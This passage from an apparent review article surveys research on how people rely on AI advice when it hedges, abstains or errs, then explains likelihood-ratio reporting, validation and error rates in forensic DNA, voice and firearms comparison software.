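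The researchers then stated in the question how much credit an abstention would earn. All four models abstained more often as this credit rose, but not often enough. When the effective penalty for an error was 3 points, every model without the check had a negative average score, so it would have scored higher by answering nothing. At that penalty, a negative score means that more than a quarter of the model's answers were wrong, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

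These questions are obscure, and error rates on everyday ones are probably lower. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not intend to rank the models, all of which now have successors. An organisation can run the same test on a current model with a few hundred questions from its own work, provided it includes some that have no answer and knows the answers to the rest.

The check also removes some right answers. For GPT-5 it removed 30 points of wrong answers and 7 points of right ones, and for Gemini 3 Pro 19 and 10. Ignoring the cost of asking the model three times, the check is worthwhile for all four models if a wrong answer does at least a little more than half as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong drug dose easily meets that condition, but a wrong suggestion for the title of a staff newsletter probably does not.

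## How people act on confidence signals and missing advice

Even when a system withholds the answers it should, decisions may not improve, because the operator may ignore the signal, misread it or have no better answer of her own. Developers therefore have to test the person and the system together. Many experiments instead ask people how much they trust the system, which is easier to measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people follow a system at the right times. For example, someone may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with her.

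### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers usually ask for a decision, show the advice and then let the person revise the decision. Twenty of the 22 experiments worked this way. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains why the first decision is needed. If the person and the system agree from the start, nobody can tell whether she relied on the system or reached the same answer herself. Two rates summarise the cases in which they disagree:

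- relative AI reliance: of the cases where she was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which she switched
- relative self-reliance: of the cases where she was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which she kept her answer

Suppose a radiologist and X-ray software each judge whether 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung. Both are right about 850 patients, only the software is right about 80, only the radiologist is right about 40, and both are wrong about 30. The table compares four ways she could respond to the software's answers, assuming she never changes an answer the software agrees with.

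| Radiologist | Own errors corrected (of 80) | Right answers kept (of 40) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the software | 0 | 40 | 89.0% |
| Always follows it | 80 | 0 | 93.0% |
| Usually follows it | 76 | 10 | 93.6% |
| Follows it selectively | 60 | 30 | 94.0% |

The third radiologist would probably report more trust in the software than the fourth, but she makes slightly worse decisions.

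An older measure counts every case where the person's final answer matches the system's wrong answer as over-reliance. By that measure, the selective radiologist over-relies on 40 of the software's 70 errors (57%), although she abandoned a right answer because of the software only ten times. Ten of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used the older measure and ten used the newer one, so their results are hard to compare.

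### Warnings that point at the right cases

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) summarises a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which people accepted recommendations more often when the system displayed a high confidence score, as the designers intended. Their decisions did not improve, because the cases where the system had low confidence were also hard for people.

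Poelitz and colleagues studied a task in which the person knows something the AI does not. The person sees a target pattern and describes the pieces it needs. The AI, GPT-4.1, sees 24 similar-looking pieces but not the target, and must choose the piece the person means. The researchers showed 210 online volunteers recordings of these exchanges and asked whether they would accept each placement. Only about 36% of the placements were correct. The last column of the table is calculated from that figure and the other two columns. A decision is correct if the volunteer accepts a correct placement or questions a wrong one.

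| What the volunteers saw | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 42% |
| Message and an exact description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 56% |
| Message, description, and hedges on wrong placements only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 67% |
| Message, description, and hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 54% |
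| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 68% |

With the original message, volunteers accepted right and wrong placements equally often. Targeted hedges on about half of the wrong placements were about as useful as seeing the board, but the researchers could target them only because they knew the answers.

A real system has to rely on its own uncertainty to decide when to hedge, and in this experiment that uncertainty barely distinguished wrong placements from right ones. Of the hedged placements, 69% were wrong, compared with 64% of all placements, so hedging at random would have done almost as well. When the system hedged on a right placement, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%. The experiment shows that an uninformative hedge does not help, but not how good a signal must be before hedging is worthwhile. A developer would have to find that out for each product.

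The exact description cut acceptance of wrong placements by 21 points without requiring an estimate of uncertainty. It gave people something to compare with what they already knew. X-ray software can do the same by marking the line it identified as the edge of a collapsed lung.

### Doubt about a word, a step or a whole answer

In 2020, a confidence score was typically one number next to one label. A language model's answer can contain a dozen claims, some much more doubtful than others, so a designer also has to decide which claims each warning covers.

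Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 online volunteers eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. The volunteers could follow links or search the web before giving their own final answer, which was required. One group saw no information about uncertainty. A second saw a single score for the whole answer, and a third saw doubtful words shaded red. The fourth saw a diagram of the central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.

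| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, whether the AI was right or wrong. This may be because a few red words make the remaining words look verified.

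The diagram did not increase agreement, but people checked less when they saw it. According to the paper's estimates, they clicked a link on 32% of questions with the diagram, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25% compared with 34%. One volunteer explained that the tool already summarised the key information. Since checking takes time, this would be a good result if the scores were reliable, but they came from the same model that had got half the questions wrong.

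Besides varying the level of detail in the three displays, the researchers calculated the scores by different methods and drew them as a bar, a diagram and a heat map. The results may therefore reflect the quality of the scores or the way they were drawn. The experiment gives designers a reason to test detailed displays, but it does not show that word-level warnings always increase agreement.

### People stop saying "I don't know"

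An operator can decline to answer in a hard case, which may lead to a second scan or another opinion. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied how having an AI answer available affects this choice. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. They chose details that online text seldom mentions, and their model, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all the questions wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

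In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives the share of questions that participants declined to answer.

| Study | Participants | How the AI's answer appeared | No money at stake: without AI → with AI | Money at stake: without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | Live, on request | 36% → 6% | – |
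| 1b | 310 | Recorded, on request | 44% → 3% | – |
| 2 | 812 | Recorded, on request | 17% → 1% | 21% → 2% |
| 3 | 843 | Recorded, on request | 32% → 2% | 41% → 8% |
| 4 | 853 | Recorded, shown automatically | 35% → 1% | 39% → 7% |

In Study 2, participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, access to the AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 and lowered the share of right answers from 28% to 10%. Some participants must have given up answers they would have got right alone, so the AI did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge.

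Financial incentives helped slightly in Study 2. Participants asked for the AI's answer on 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 without them, and got 17% right instead of 10%. But they declined only 2% of the questions and got about 81% wrong. Under the payment rule, they lost an average of 6.4 cents per question, while those without the AI lost about 1.3 cents. Declining every question would have lost them nothing.

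These figures do not show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, because the researchers picked questions the model would get wrong. When they tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. If advice is usually right, it is sensible to take it rather than decline. The experiments are most relevant to cases where a system should abstain because its answers are often wrong.

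### Hedging a weak answer or withholding it

When an answer is doubtful, the system can show it with a warning or hide it. Marcoccia and colleagues' results support hiding it, because people who saw no answer were far more willing to admit that they did not know. But the AI's answers in those experiments carried no warnings, so whether a hedge would have preserved some of that willingness is untested. In the puzzle experiment, volunteers still accepted 34% of the wrong placements that carried a hedge.

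The better choice also depends on how good the operator is without help. Suppose the software is right in a share *r* of the doubtful cases and the operator alone in a share *h*. If the screen shows the software's answer with a hedge, she accepts right answers at a rate *a* and wrong ones at a rate *b*, and otherwise keeps her own answer. If her errors are unrelated to the software's, then:

- cases gained by showing the answer: *r* × *a* × (1 − *h*)
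- cases lost by showing it: (1 − *r*) × *b* × *h*

If she accepts right and wrong answers equally often, showing the answer helps only if the software is right more often than she is. The better she is at telling them apart, the weaker the answers that are still worth showing. For hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty, the volunteers in the puzzle experiment accepted 49% of the right placements and 41% of the wrong ones. With those rates:

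| Operator's accuracy alone | Show the hedged answer if the software is right in more than |
|---|---|
| 30% | 26% of the doubtful cases |
| 50% | 46% |
| 80% | 77% |

The same doubtful answer might therefore help a junior doctor at night and harm a specialist's decisions. The calculation gives every error equal weight and leaves out the option of declining. If a wrong diagnosis is much worse than a delayed one, the software must be more accurate than the table suggests before its doubtful answers are worth showing to anyone.

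In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi and colleagues (2021) studied people who worked on real conservation data with an AI system that referred some cases to them. The researchers varied whether people saw the system's prediction and whether they knew it had referred the case, and these messages significantly changed how accurate people were. Developers who decide which cases to refer based on how accurate experts are when working alone may therefore choose the wrong ones.

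In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), an AI made predictions about several conditions for each patient and withheld those that might do harm. Withholding them partly offset the damage that inaccurate predictions did to clinicians' treatment decisions. But clinicians who were told that the AI had abstained missed significantly more conditions. They may have read the missing prediction as a sign that the AI had found nothing. If so, writing "not assessed" next to the condition would be safer than leaving a blank, though a hospital should test this wording before relying on it.

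The clinicians' errors matter especially in screening, where the main purpose is to avoid missing disease. A hospital could reasonably keep showing uncertain positive findings there and withhold only uncertain negative ones.

### What abstention does to later advice

When people use the same system repeatedly, an abstention on one task may affect how they treat its advice on later ones. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, with 455 online participants who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice. The AI advised one group on every task but showed the other group "No advice available" on two of the first six. The researchers compared how often participants switched to the AI's recommendation on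 the last two tasks, when both groups received advice.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The experts were the quarter of participants who rated their own financial skills highest. The effect differed significantly, in the statistical sense, between experts and the other participants, but the drop among the others was not significant by itself. The quality of participants' choices before they saw advice did not predict how they responded to abstention.

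Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in the experts' acceptance of advice. Among experts whose first choice was poor, acceptance fell from 57% early on to 41% later when the system always gave advice, but rose from 61% to 67% when it sometimes abstained. These figures come from only 182 responses.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to reduced mental effort. Experts reported less effort when the AI sometimes abstained (2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6), and they had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own views. But the researchers estimate that the reduced effort raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, so most of the 15-point difference has another cause.

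The experiment isolated people's reactions to abstention by having the AI abstain at random. Its advice was always sound, but participants read that it gave advice when its input would be beneficial. A real system abstains on hard cases, so people get no help where they are most likely to need it. This could easily make less confident users react worse.

Accepting more of the AI's advice did not always lead to better decisions. Each task had two equally good options, and on the last two tasks the AI recommended the second to anyone who had already picked the first, so switching did not improve their choice. An exploratory analysis suggests that abstention improved experts' final choices relative to other people's. This result is encouraging for organisations whose specialists have stopped reading the software's advice, but it needs to be tested with a system that abstains for a reason.

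### Users prefer a wrong answer to a refusal

Even a justified refusal can annoy people. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, asked 599 online volunteers to rate 18 answers to general questions about subjects such as health and law. Depending on the group, the AI refused none, two or four of the questions. Half of its other answers were right and half were wrong.

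Volunteers could to some extent tell right answers from wrong ones, rating the right ones about 0.8 points more accurate on a five-point scale. They were still more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals. Satisfaction with a plain refusal averaged only 1.2. Explaining the refusal briefly, for example by saying that the AI had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction to 1.9 when the AI refused two questions. When it refused four, the increase was too small to be statistically reliable.

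Two studies found no sign that declining some questions makes a system's other answers more credible. Nahar and colleagues found that people rated the remaining answers as equally accurate whether or not the AI had refused to answer other questions. Wolczynski and colleagues found that abstention did not raise the experts' confidence in the AI's recommendations. If an organisation wants operators to know that the answers they see have passed a strict threshold, it should tell them so and give the error rate above that threshold.

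The ratings are also a reason not to train a model on user satisfaction alone. Kalai and colleagues showed that most benchmarks reward guessing, and satisfaction scores would do the same. Refusals lowered the volunteers' ratings of individual answers, but overall ratings of the AI hardly differed between groups. However, people who strongly disliked uncertainty preferred the AI that never refused. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, so giving them the definite answers they want would expose them to more errors. The volunteers did not have to act on the answers, and someone about to take a drug might value a refusal more.

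### Deciding before the advice appears

An operator who records her own judgement before seeing the system's answer will notice if she then adopts that answer instead. This matters most where the organisation wants two independent opinions, for example when an examiner compares two faces that an algorithm has already scored. Raees and Papangelis list second opinions and cognitive forcing (interface features that make people think before they accept advice) among the few measures that improved appropriate reliance. Displaying the AI's uncertainty had no clear effect.

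The drawback of having people choose before they see the advice is that they may defend their first answer. In the study by Wolczynski and colleagues, all participants chose first, and the experts who received constant advice still rejected most of it at the end, although it was sound. Under-reliance may even be more common than over-reliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review that found this across many kinds of system.

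Recording a first judgement takes time that is hard to justify for thousands of routine cases. A hospital could require it for cases near the threshold and for a random sample of the rest. The sample would let the hospital calculate both reliance rates for its own staff, which it cannot do if they always see the software's answer first.

### Words, numbers and track records

No experiment described here compares confidence stated in words with confidence stated in numbers while keeping everything else the same. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, compared ways of wording a language model's uncertainty, and later papers summarise the result differently. Poelitz and colleagues say that hedging lowered people's confidence and acceptance without improving accuracy. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, "I'm not sure, but…" reduced reliance when the model was wrong,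 while an impersonal phrase such as "there is uncertainty" had less effect. Both summaries can be true only if people also rejected more correct answers.

The later experiments focus on whether a system is really less accurate when it hedges, which matters more than how the hedge is worded. In the puzzle experiment, all the hedges used the same words, but only those that marked less accurate answers helped.

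Numbers are practical because an organisation can attach rules to them, such as a second reading for anything below 80%, and can easily check their calibration. Words are quicker to read, but two radiologists may understand "probable" differently. A sensible compromise is a number with an instruction, for example "62%: order a second view", though none of the experiments above tested this format.

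Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the accuracy people observed affected their acceptance of a system's output more than the confidence it stated. In many jobs, operators never see how accurate the system is because they do not learn how cases turned out. A monthly list of how often the system was right at each confidence level could give them some of that information.

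### How many referrals one person can handle

Each referral leaves people with less attention for the next one. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research on clinical software in which large numbers of recommendations caused alert fatigue, meaning that staff accepted far fewer of them. They also cite a field study of AI tools in three radiology departments. In two of them, reconciling the AI's results with their own was so demanding that the radiologists stopped taking the AI's results into account.

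This makes a limit on referrals per person plausible, but none of these studies tested one or suggests a number. Anyone setting a limit must also decide what happens to the cases above it. Suppose the X-ray software flags 58 images a day and a radiologist can examine 30 of them carefully. The hospital can add staff, leave the other 28 in the ordinary queue without the software's answer, or have the software flag fewer images and accept more missed errors. It should not let the software decide the extra cases automatically, because those are cases the software was unsure about.

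The hospital can find a suitable limit by mixing images with known diagnoses into the referrals and recording how radiologists' accuracy changes over the day. If a radiologist catches 90% of the errors among her first 20 referrals but only 70% after 40, the extra referrals are less safe than they look. The earlier calculations of when referral is worthwhile treated human accuracy as fixed, so they overstate the benefit once the queue gets long.

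### From online volunteers to professionals

Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people, and nearly half involved tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. The newer experiments on hedges, film questions, finance and refusals also used online volunteers, and Villavicencio and colleagues excluded people with medical jobs. Volunteers differ from professionals in what they know, how an error affects them and how long they use a system.

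Users' own knowledge probably matters most when a system warns that its answer may be wrong. The warning is useful if the user can then find a better answer, which a radiologist often can and a volunteer with a hard medical question often cannot. Uncertainty displays did not raise volunteers' accuracy, but this is weak evidence that they would fail with specialists. Professionals may, however, reject good advice more often. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research in which experienced radiologists tended to ignore correct AI advice that contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled by incorrect advice.

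It is less clear how the film experiments apply to workplaces. An incentive of ten cents per question restored only a little of people's willingness to decline to answer, and doctors have much stronger reasons to be careful. They also have less time, and their employers may expect an answer for every patient. The effect is likely to run in the same direction in many workplaces, but the drop from 36% to 6% can't be used to estimate its size there.

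The study of clinicians deserves more weight than any one of the many volunteer experiments, because its participants had the relevant training. It found that notices saying the system had abstained led to missed conditions, which is a good reason for a hospital to test its messages on its own staff.

Such a test needs many cases. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a new warning reduces acceptance of the software's errors from 57% to 36%, the improvement that well-aimed hedges produced in the puzzle experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, it needs about 90 judgements of wrong answers with the warning and 90 without it. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases, that takes about 1,800 ordinary cases for each version. It is better to spread known errors thinly over several weeks of normal cases, with a second reader checking each one before it can affect a patient.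 Putting them all in one session would be faster, but staff would soon notice that the software was often wrong and become more suspicious than they are in normal work.

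## Limits of software used on DNA and voice evidence

A forensic examiner compares evidence and reports a conclusion but, unlike a radiologist using X-ray software, does not decide what to do next. That decision belongs to a court, which hears alibis and witnesses that the examiner never sees. Software that compares DNA or voices therefore usually reports how strongly the evidence supports one explanation over another. The samples and the tests behind the software limit how strong that reported support can justifiably be.

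### Why the software reports a strength

The usual measure is the likelihood ratio (LR), which an earlier section used to correct a voice comparison score:

LR = P(evidence if the samples share a source) / P(evidence if they do not)

Suppose the caller in a ransom recording and the suspect pronounce one vowel in the same unusual way. If the suspect made the call, there is a 90% chance of hearing that pronunciation in the recording. If another man from the same region made it, the chance is 3%. The likelihood ratio is 90 / 3 = 30.

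As in the earlier example of searching a large collection of recordings, the likelihood ratio only multiplies the starting odds, which the court draws from the other evidence. A ratio of 30 therefore does not mean the odds are 30 to 1 that the suspect made the call.

The examiner usually can't say which starting odds apply, and it is not the examiner's job to weigh a wrongful conviction against a wrongful acquittal. If the software declared a match above a fixed threshold, the choice of threshold would settle both matters for the court. Reporting a likelihood ratio instead also has a technical advantage. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013) points out that a likelihood ratio can be well calibrated over a wide range of thresholds at once, so users who weigh the two errors differently can apply their own thresholds. In its series of speaker recognition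 evaluations, NIST first asked for likelihood ratios instead of decisions in 2012.

### What a misleading ratio costs

To test such software, a developer runs it on pairs with a known answer and calculates the log-likelihood-ratio cost, written C_llr:

C_llr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-source pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-source pairs]

For a same-source pair, the penalty grows as the ratio falls, because a low ratio is misleading. A ratio of 100 gets a penalty of log₂(1.01), or about 0.01. A ratio of 1, which favours neither side, gets log₂(2) = 1, and a ratio of 0.01 gets log₂(101), or about 6.7.

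| LR given to a same-source pair | Supports | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Same source | 0.01 |
| 10 | Same source | 0.14 |
| 1 | Neither | 1 |
| 0.1 | Different sources | 3.5 |
| 0.01 | Different sources | 6.7 |
| 0.000001 | Different sources | 19.9 |

When two samples share a source, reporting a likelihood ratio of 100 instead of 1 lowers the penalty by 0.99, while reporting 0.01 raises it by 5.7. Suppose a developer is unsure what the software should report for difficult pairs, half of which share a source. Reporting 1 for all of them gives an average penalty of 1. Reporting either 100 or 0.01 gives a lower average only if the software picks the right direction for more than about 85% of the pairs. Even at 85%, those ratios would overstate the evidence. Software that is right 85% of the time should report 85/15, or about 5.7, when it favours a shared source and the inverse when it favours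 different sources, which lowers the average penalty to 0.61.

A system that always reports a likelihood ratio of 1 has a C_llr of 1, and *Calculating LRs for presence of body fluids from mRNA assay data* (2022) states that any system with a C_llr below 1 improves decisions. Above 1, the ratios mislead more than they inform. *Gaussian Mixture Models of Between-Source Variation for Likelihood Ratio Computation* splits C_llr into the lowest value that could be reached by rescaling the ratios without changing their order, and a remainder due to poor calibration. If a system has a C_llr of 0.6 and the lowest possible value is 0.2, recalibration could remove up to 0.4 without making the software any better at comparing voices.

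The claim about improved decisions holds on average, for cases like the test cases and for even starting odds. The average can also hide a few severe errors. If the software gives one same-source pair in a hundred a ratio of one in a million, those pairs add only 0.1 to the C_llr. Developers therefore also draw a Tippett plot, which shows the share of same-source and different-source pairs that fall beyond each ratio. *Validation of an ECAPA-TDNN system for Forensic Automatic Speaker Recognition* (2023), which tests voice comparison software under casework conditions, uses both the C_llr and the plot.

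The log likelihood ratio cost, a measure of how well automated forensic systems perform, has no accepted pass mark. In *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024) studied 136 publications on automated systems and concluded that it is unclear what counts as a good value, beyond the fixed points of 0 (perfect) and 1 (uninformative). They also found that use of the measure depends heavily on the field, and that papers on DNA analysis do not use it at all.

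### What DNA software takes in and returns

A crime laboratory copies about twenty short stretches of DNA, called loci, whose length varies between people. Everyone has two versions, or alleles, at each locus, one from each parent. An instrument draws a chart with a peak for each allele, and the height of the peak roughly reflects the amount of DNA with that allele. If several people touched a knife, their peaks appear on the same chart.

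Probabilistic genotyping software tries to work out which combinations of profiles could have produced the chart. The analyst supplies the peaks, the number of people she thinks contributed, the suspect's profile and the frequency of each allele in the population. She also needs settings that describe how much peaks vary in her laboratory. STRmix, a widely used program, then works roughly as follows:

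1. It proposes a profile for each contributor, along with each person's share of the DNA and how degraded it is.
2. It predicts the peaks that this proposal would produce.
3. It gives the proposal more weight the better the prediction fits the real peaks.
4. It repeats this many thousands of times.
5. It compares how probable the chart is if the suspect contributed with how probable it is if an unknown person did.

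Suppose two people contributed to a sample and the chart shows four alleles, A, B, C and D, each with a frequency of 10%. The suspect has C and D. If the peaks for A and B are four times as high as those for C and D, the larger contributor almost certainly has A and B, and the smaller contributor C and D. The probability that a random person has C and D is 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2%, so the likelihood ratio for the suspect being the smaller contributor is 50. If all four peaks are equally high, there are six ways to divide the alleles between the two people, and the ratio falls to about 8.

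The software multiplies the ratios across loci. Ten loci like the first give a ratio of about 10¹⁷, while ten like the second give about 1.6 billion. Much of the strength of the result therefore comes from the peak heights, and anything that makes them hard to interpret weakens it.

The number of contributors to a DNA mixture is partly a guess. Three people can have at most six alleles at a locus, so seven alleles mean at least four people. But people share alleles, so a mixture from four people may not show more than six at any locus. If the analyst then assumes three contributors, the software has to fit three profiles to four people's DNA, and it may give a real contributor a likelihood ratio below 1.

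The smallest contributor's share matters because DNA from a few cells may not produce every peak. A human cell contains about 6.6 picograms of DNA. In a 500-picogram sample, someone with a 20% share left about 15 cells' worth, and someone with a 5% share left about four. Copying the DNA also produces small false peaks next to the real ones, often up to about a tenth of their height. However large the sample is, the real peaks of a person with 5% of the DNA can be hard to distinguish from the false peaks of a person with 80%.

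Degradation breaks long stretches of DNA first. A contributor's DNA that has been in the sun for weeks may produce peaks only at the shorter loci, so the likelihood ratio is based on fewer loci.

When a DNA sample contains little information, good software returns a likelihood ratio close to 1. This is useful because it means the court should not count the DNA for or against the suspect. The dangerous error is a high ratio, such as a million, for someone whose DNA is not in the sample.

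### How far the tests reach

In September 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of scientists who advised the White House, reviewed the published tests of programs that interpret DNA mixtures. The council accepted some of the programs for mixtures of three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the intact DNA and the total amount of DNA was above the method's minimum. It wanted more evidence for more complex mixtures, preferably from researchers independent of the developers.

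The developers of STRmix responded with *Internal validation of STRmix* (Bright and colleagues, 2018), which pooled tests from 31 laboratories on 2,825 mixtures of three to six people. As the number of contributors rose and a person's amount of DNA fell, the ratios moved towards 1 both for people who had contributed and for people who had not. Software should behave this way as information runs out, and the result is good evidence that reliability does not end abruptly at three people and 20%. But because developers of the software took part in the study, it only partly met the council's request. The pooled result also doesn't show how well the software performs on a particular combination, such as five contributors with degraded DNA, just as overall accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy for one group of X-ray patients.

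NIST's review, *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, released as a draft in 2021, concluded that laboratories had not made enough data public for outsiders to assess how reliable mixture interpretation is. Laboratories had done many tests, but outsiders often could not find out whether those tests covered mixtures like the one in a given case. The review did not replace the council's range with a wider one.

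Very large ratios would be hard to check even with all the data. If a system is well calibrated, its ratios for non-contributors average 1, so at most one non-contributor in 1,000 can get a ratio of 1,000 or more. A laboratory can compare its test mixtures with 100,000 non-contributors' profiles and see whether more than about 100 reach 1,000. Testing a ratio of 10¹⁷ this way would require more profiles than there are people. A ratio that large depends on the model of the peaks and on the multiplication across loci, which the tests support only indirectly.

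### The Hillary case

Software may pass these tests and still be unproven in the laboratory that produced the chart. In 2016, Oral Nicholas Hillary was awaiting trial in upstate New York for the murder of twelve-year-old Garrett Phillips. The prosecution wanted to use a tiny amount of DNA from under the boy's fingernail. Analysis with the program TrueAllele was inconclusive, but analysis with another program, STRmix, linked the DNA to Hillary.

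Judge Felix Catena excluded the STRmix results because the New York State Police laboratory, which had processed the sample, had not validated STRmix internally. Hillary was acquitted that September.

The ruling did not reject STRmix in general, and other courts have admitted its results. The judge's reason is technically sound because the size of random variations and false peaks depends on a laboratory's chemicals, instruments and procedures. If peaks vary more in a laboratory than the software's settings assume, the software will count chance differences in height as evidence and report a ratio too far from 1. Each laboratory therefore has to measure this variation on its own known samples, just as a hospital has to test software on its own X-ray machine.

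The disagreement between the programs is harder to interpret, because two programs with different models can reasonably give different ratios for a tiny sample, and an inconclusive result from one does not prove the other wrong. But a court that hears only the stronger result cannot tell how much of that result's strength comes from the choice of program.

### Voice recordings and the conditions of the case

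DNA laboratories can standardise much of their work, but voice examiners cannot control how a kidnapper makes a call. They might have to compare eight seconds of shouting over a mobile phone beside a road with an hour of calm speech in an interview room. A test on clean recordings would reveal very little about how the software handles this pair.

Morrison and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison*, considered how to decide whether a system is good enough for a court to use its output. The group included researchers, practitioners who had presented test results to courts, and people with legal expertise. They agreed that the tests must reflect the conditions of the case and use speakers from the relevant population. Other fields have the same requirement. For skeletal remains, *Calculation of likelihood ratios for inference of biological sex* requires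 test data that represent the population and the conditions, have a known answer for each item, and do not overlap with the training data.

For the ransom call, the examiner would first write down whatever could affect the comparison, such as the length of each recording, the phone network, the noise, the speaker's emotional state and the time between the recordings. He would then look for one noisy call and one calm interview from each of perhaps 100 other men from the region. Pairing every call with every interview gives 100 same-speaker pairs and 9,900 different-speaker pairs. He would use some of the men to calibrate the software and the rest to calculate the C_llr. He should decide whether the C_llr is good enough before he compares the suspect with the caller, because he may be tempted to accept a poor result if he likes the answer.

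The choice of population can greatly change the ratio. In the earlier example, 3% of men from the region used the unusual vowel. If only 0.1% of men in the whole country use it, an examiner who compares the caller with the whole country gets a ratio of 900 instead of 30. Most of that increase comes from the regional accent, which the suspect shares with thousands of other men.

If no suitable recordings exist, the examiner can try to make them, for example by playing clean speech through the same type of phone connection and adding road noise. The examiner should then check that the result is realistic. Shouting is much harder to imitate because it changes the voice in ways that software cannot easily add afterwards.

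If this fails too, he should decline to report a ratio and explain which condition he could not test. Adding a caution to the number would not be enough, because the court could not know how far to discount it. Reporting a ratio of 1 would also be wrong, because it would mean that the evidence is equally probable under both explanations, which he does not know. He could rely on his ears instead only if someone had tested his listening under the same conditions.

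This rule is demanding and will keep some useful evidence out of court. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026), which is about identifying who wrote a text, says that test data should resemble the case as closely as possible, but acknowledges that such data are as hard to obtain as calibration data. Examiners could ease the shortage by sharing recordings, since many calls come over the same few phone networks.

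### Counting inconclusive results

Examiners in many fields report one of three conclusions: same source, different sources or inconclusive. An inconclusive result can mean that the sample contains too little information, that nobody has tested the method on such samples, or that two examiners disagreed. A report should state the reason, because a larger sample would help if there was too little information, but an untested method might need a new validation study.

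How inconclusive results count towards error rates is a matter of dispute. Baldwin and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons*, tested 218 firearms examiners on cartridge cases, the metal shells that a pistol ejects. In 2,178 comparisons of cases from different pistols, examiners wrongly reported the same pistol 22 times, correctly reported different pistols 1,421 times and called 735 inconclusive. The false-positive rate depends on what happens to those 735:

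| Treatment of inconclusive results | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as correct | 22 / 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Leave out | 22 / 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Count as errors | 757 / 2,178 | 34.8% |

Dror and Scurich (2020) argue in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science* that an inconclusive report can be an error if the evidence was good enough for a conclusion. They are replying to defenders of the low figures, who argue that such a report makes no claim about the source and so cannot be false. If inconclusive reports never counted as errors, an examiner could get a perfect score by calling every hard test item inconclusive and then reach firm conclusions on similar evidence in real cases.

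None of the three rates is adequate by itself. Counting every inconclusive result as an error would penalise examiners for honest caution, while the other two methods hide how often examiners gave no answer. Publishing all three outcomes separately for same-source and different-source pairs is better, just as a developer should publish coverage next to selective risk.

In this study, examiners called only 11 of 1,090 same-pistol comparisons (1%) inconclusive, compared with 34% of different-pistol comparisons. An "inconclusive" result was therefore about 33 times as likely if the pistols were different. A juror would probably treat the word as neutral, although it favoured the defendant. The figure may not apply elsewhere, because all the pistols were the same model and some laboratories do not let examiners exclude a pistol on fine marks alone.

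A likelihood ratio largely avoids this problem if the laboratory reports it. A laboratory that labels every ratio between 0.01 and 100 inconclusive would apply that label to a ratio of 0.02, even though this ratio means the evidence is 50 times as probable if the suspect is not the source as it is if the suspect is.

### Showing examiners where a model is unsure

An examiner who explains a ratio in court needs to know what produced it. In *Hierarchical Decision Ensemble(s)*, Krishnan and Hofmann (2021) propose a framework for presenting a model's results, using firearms as their example. They argue that examiners generally lack the statistical training to interpret such results, and that explanations alone do not ensure correct conclusions when the model is uncertain.

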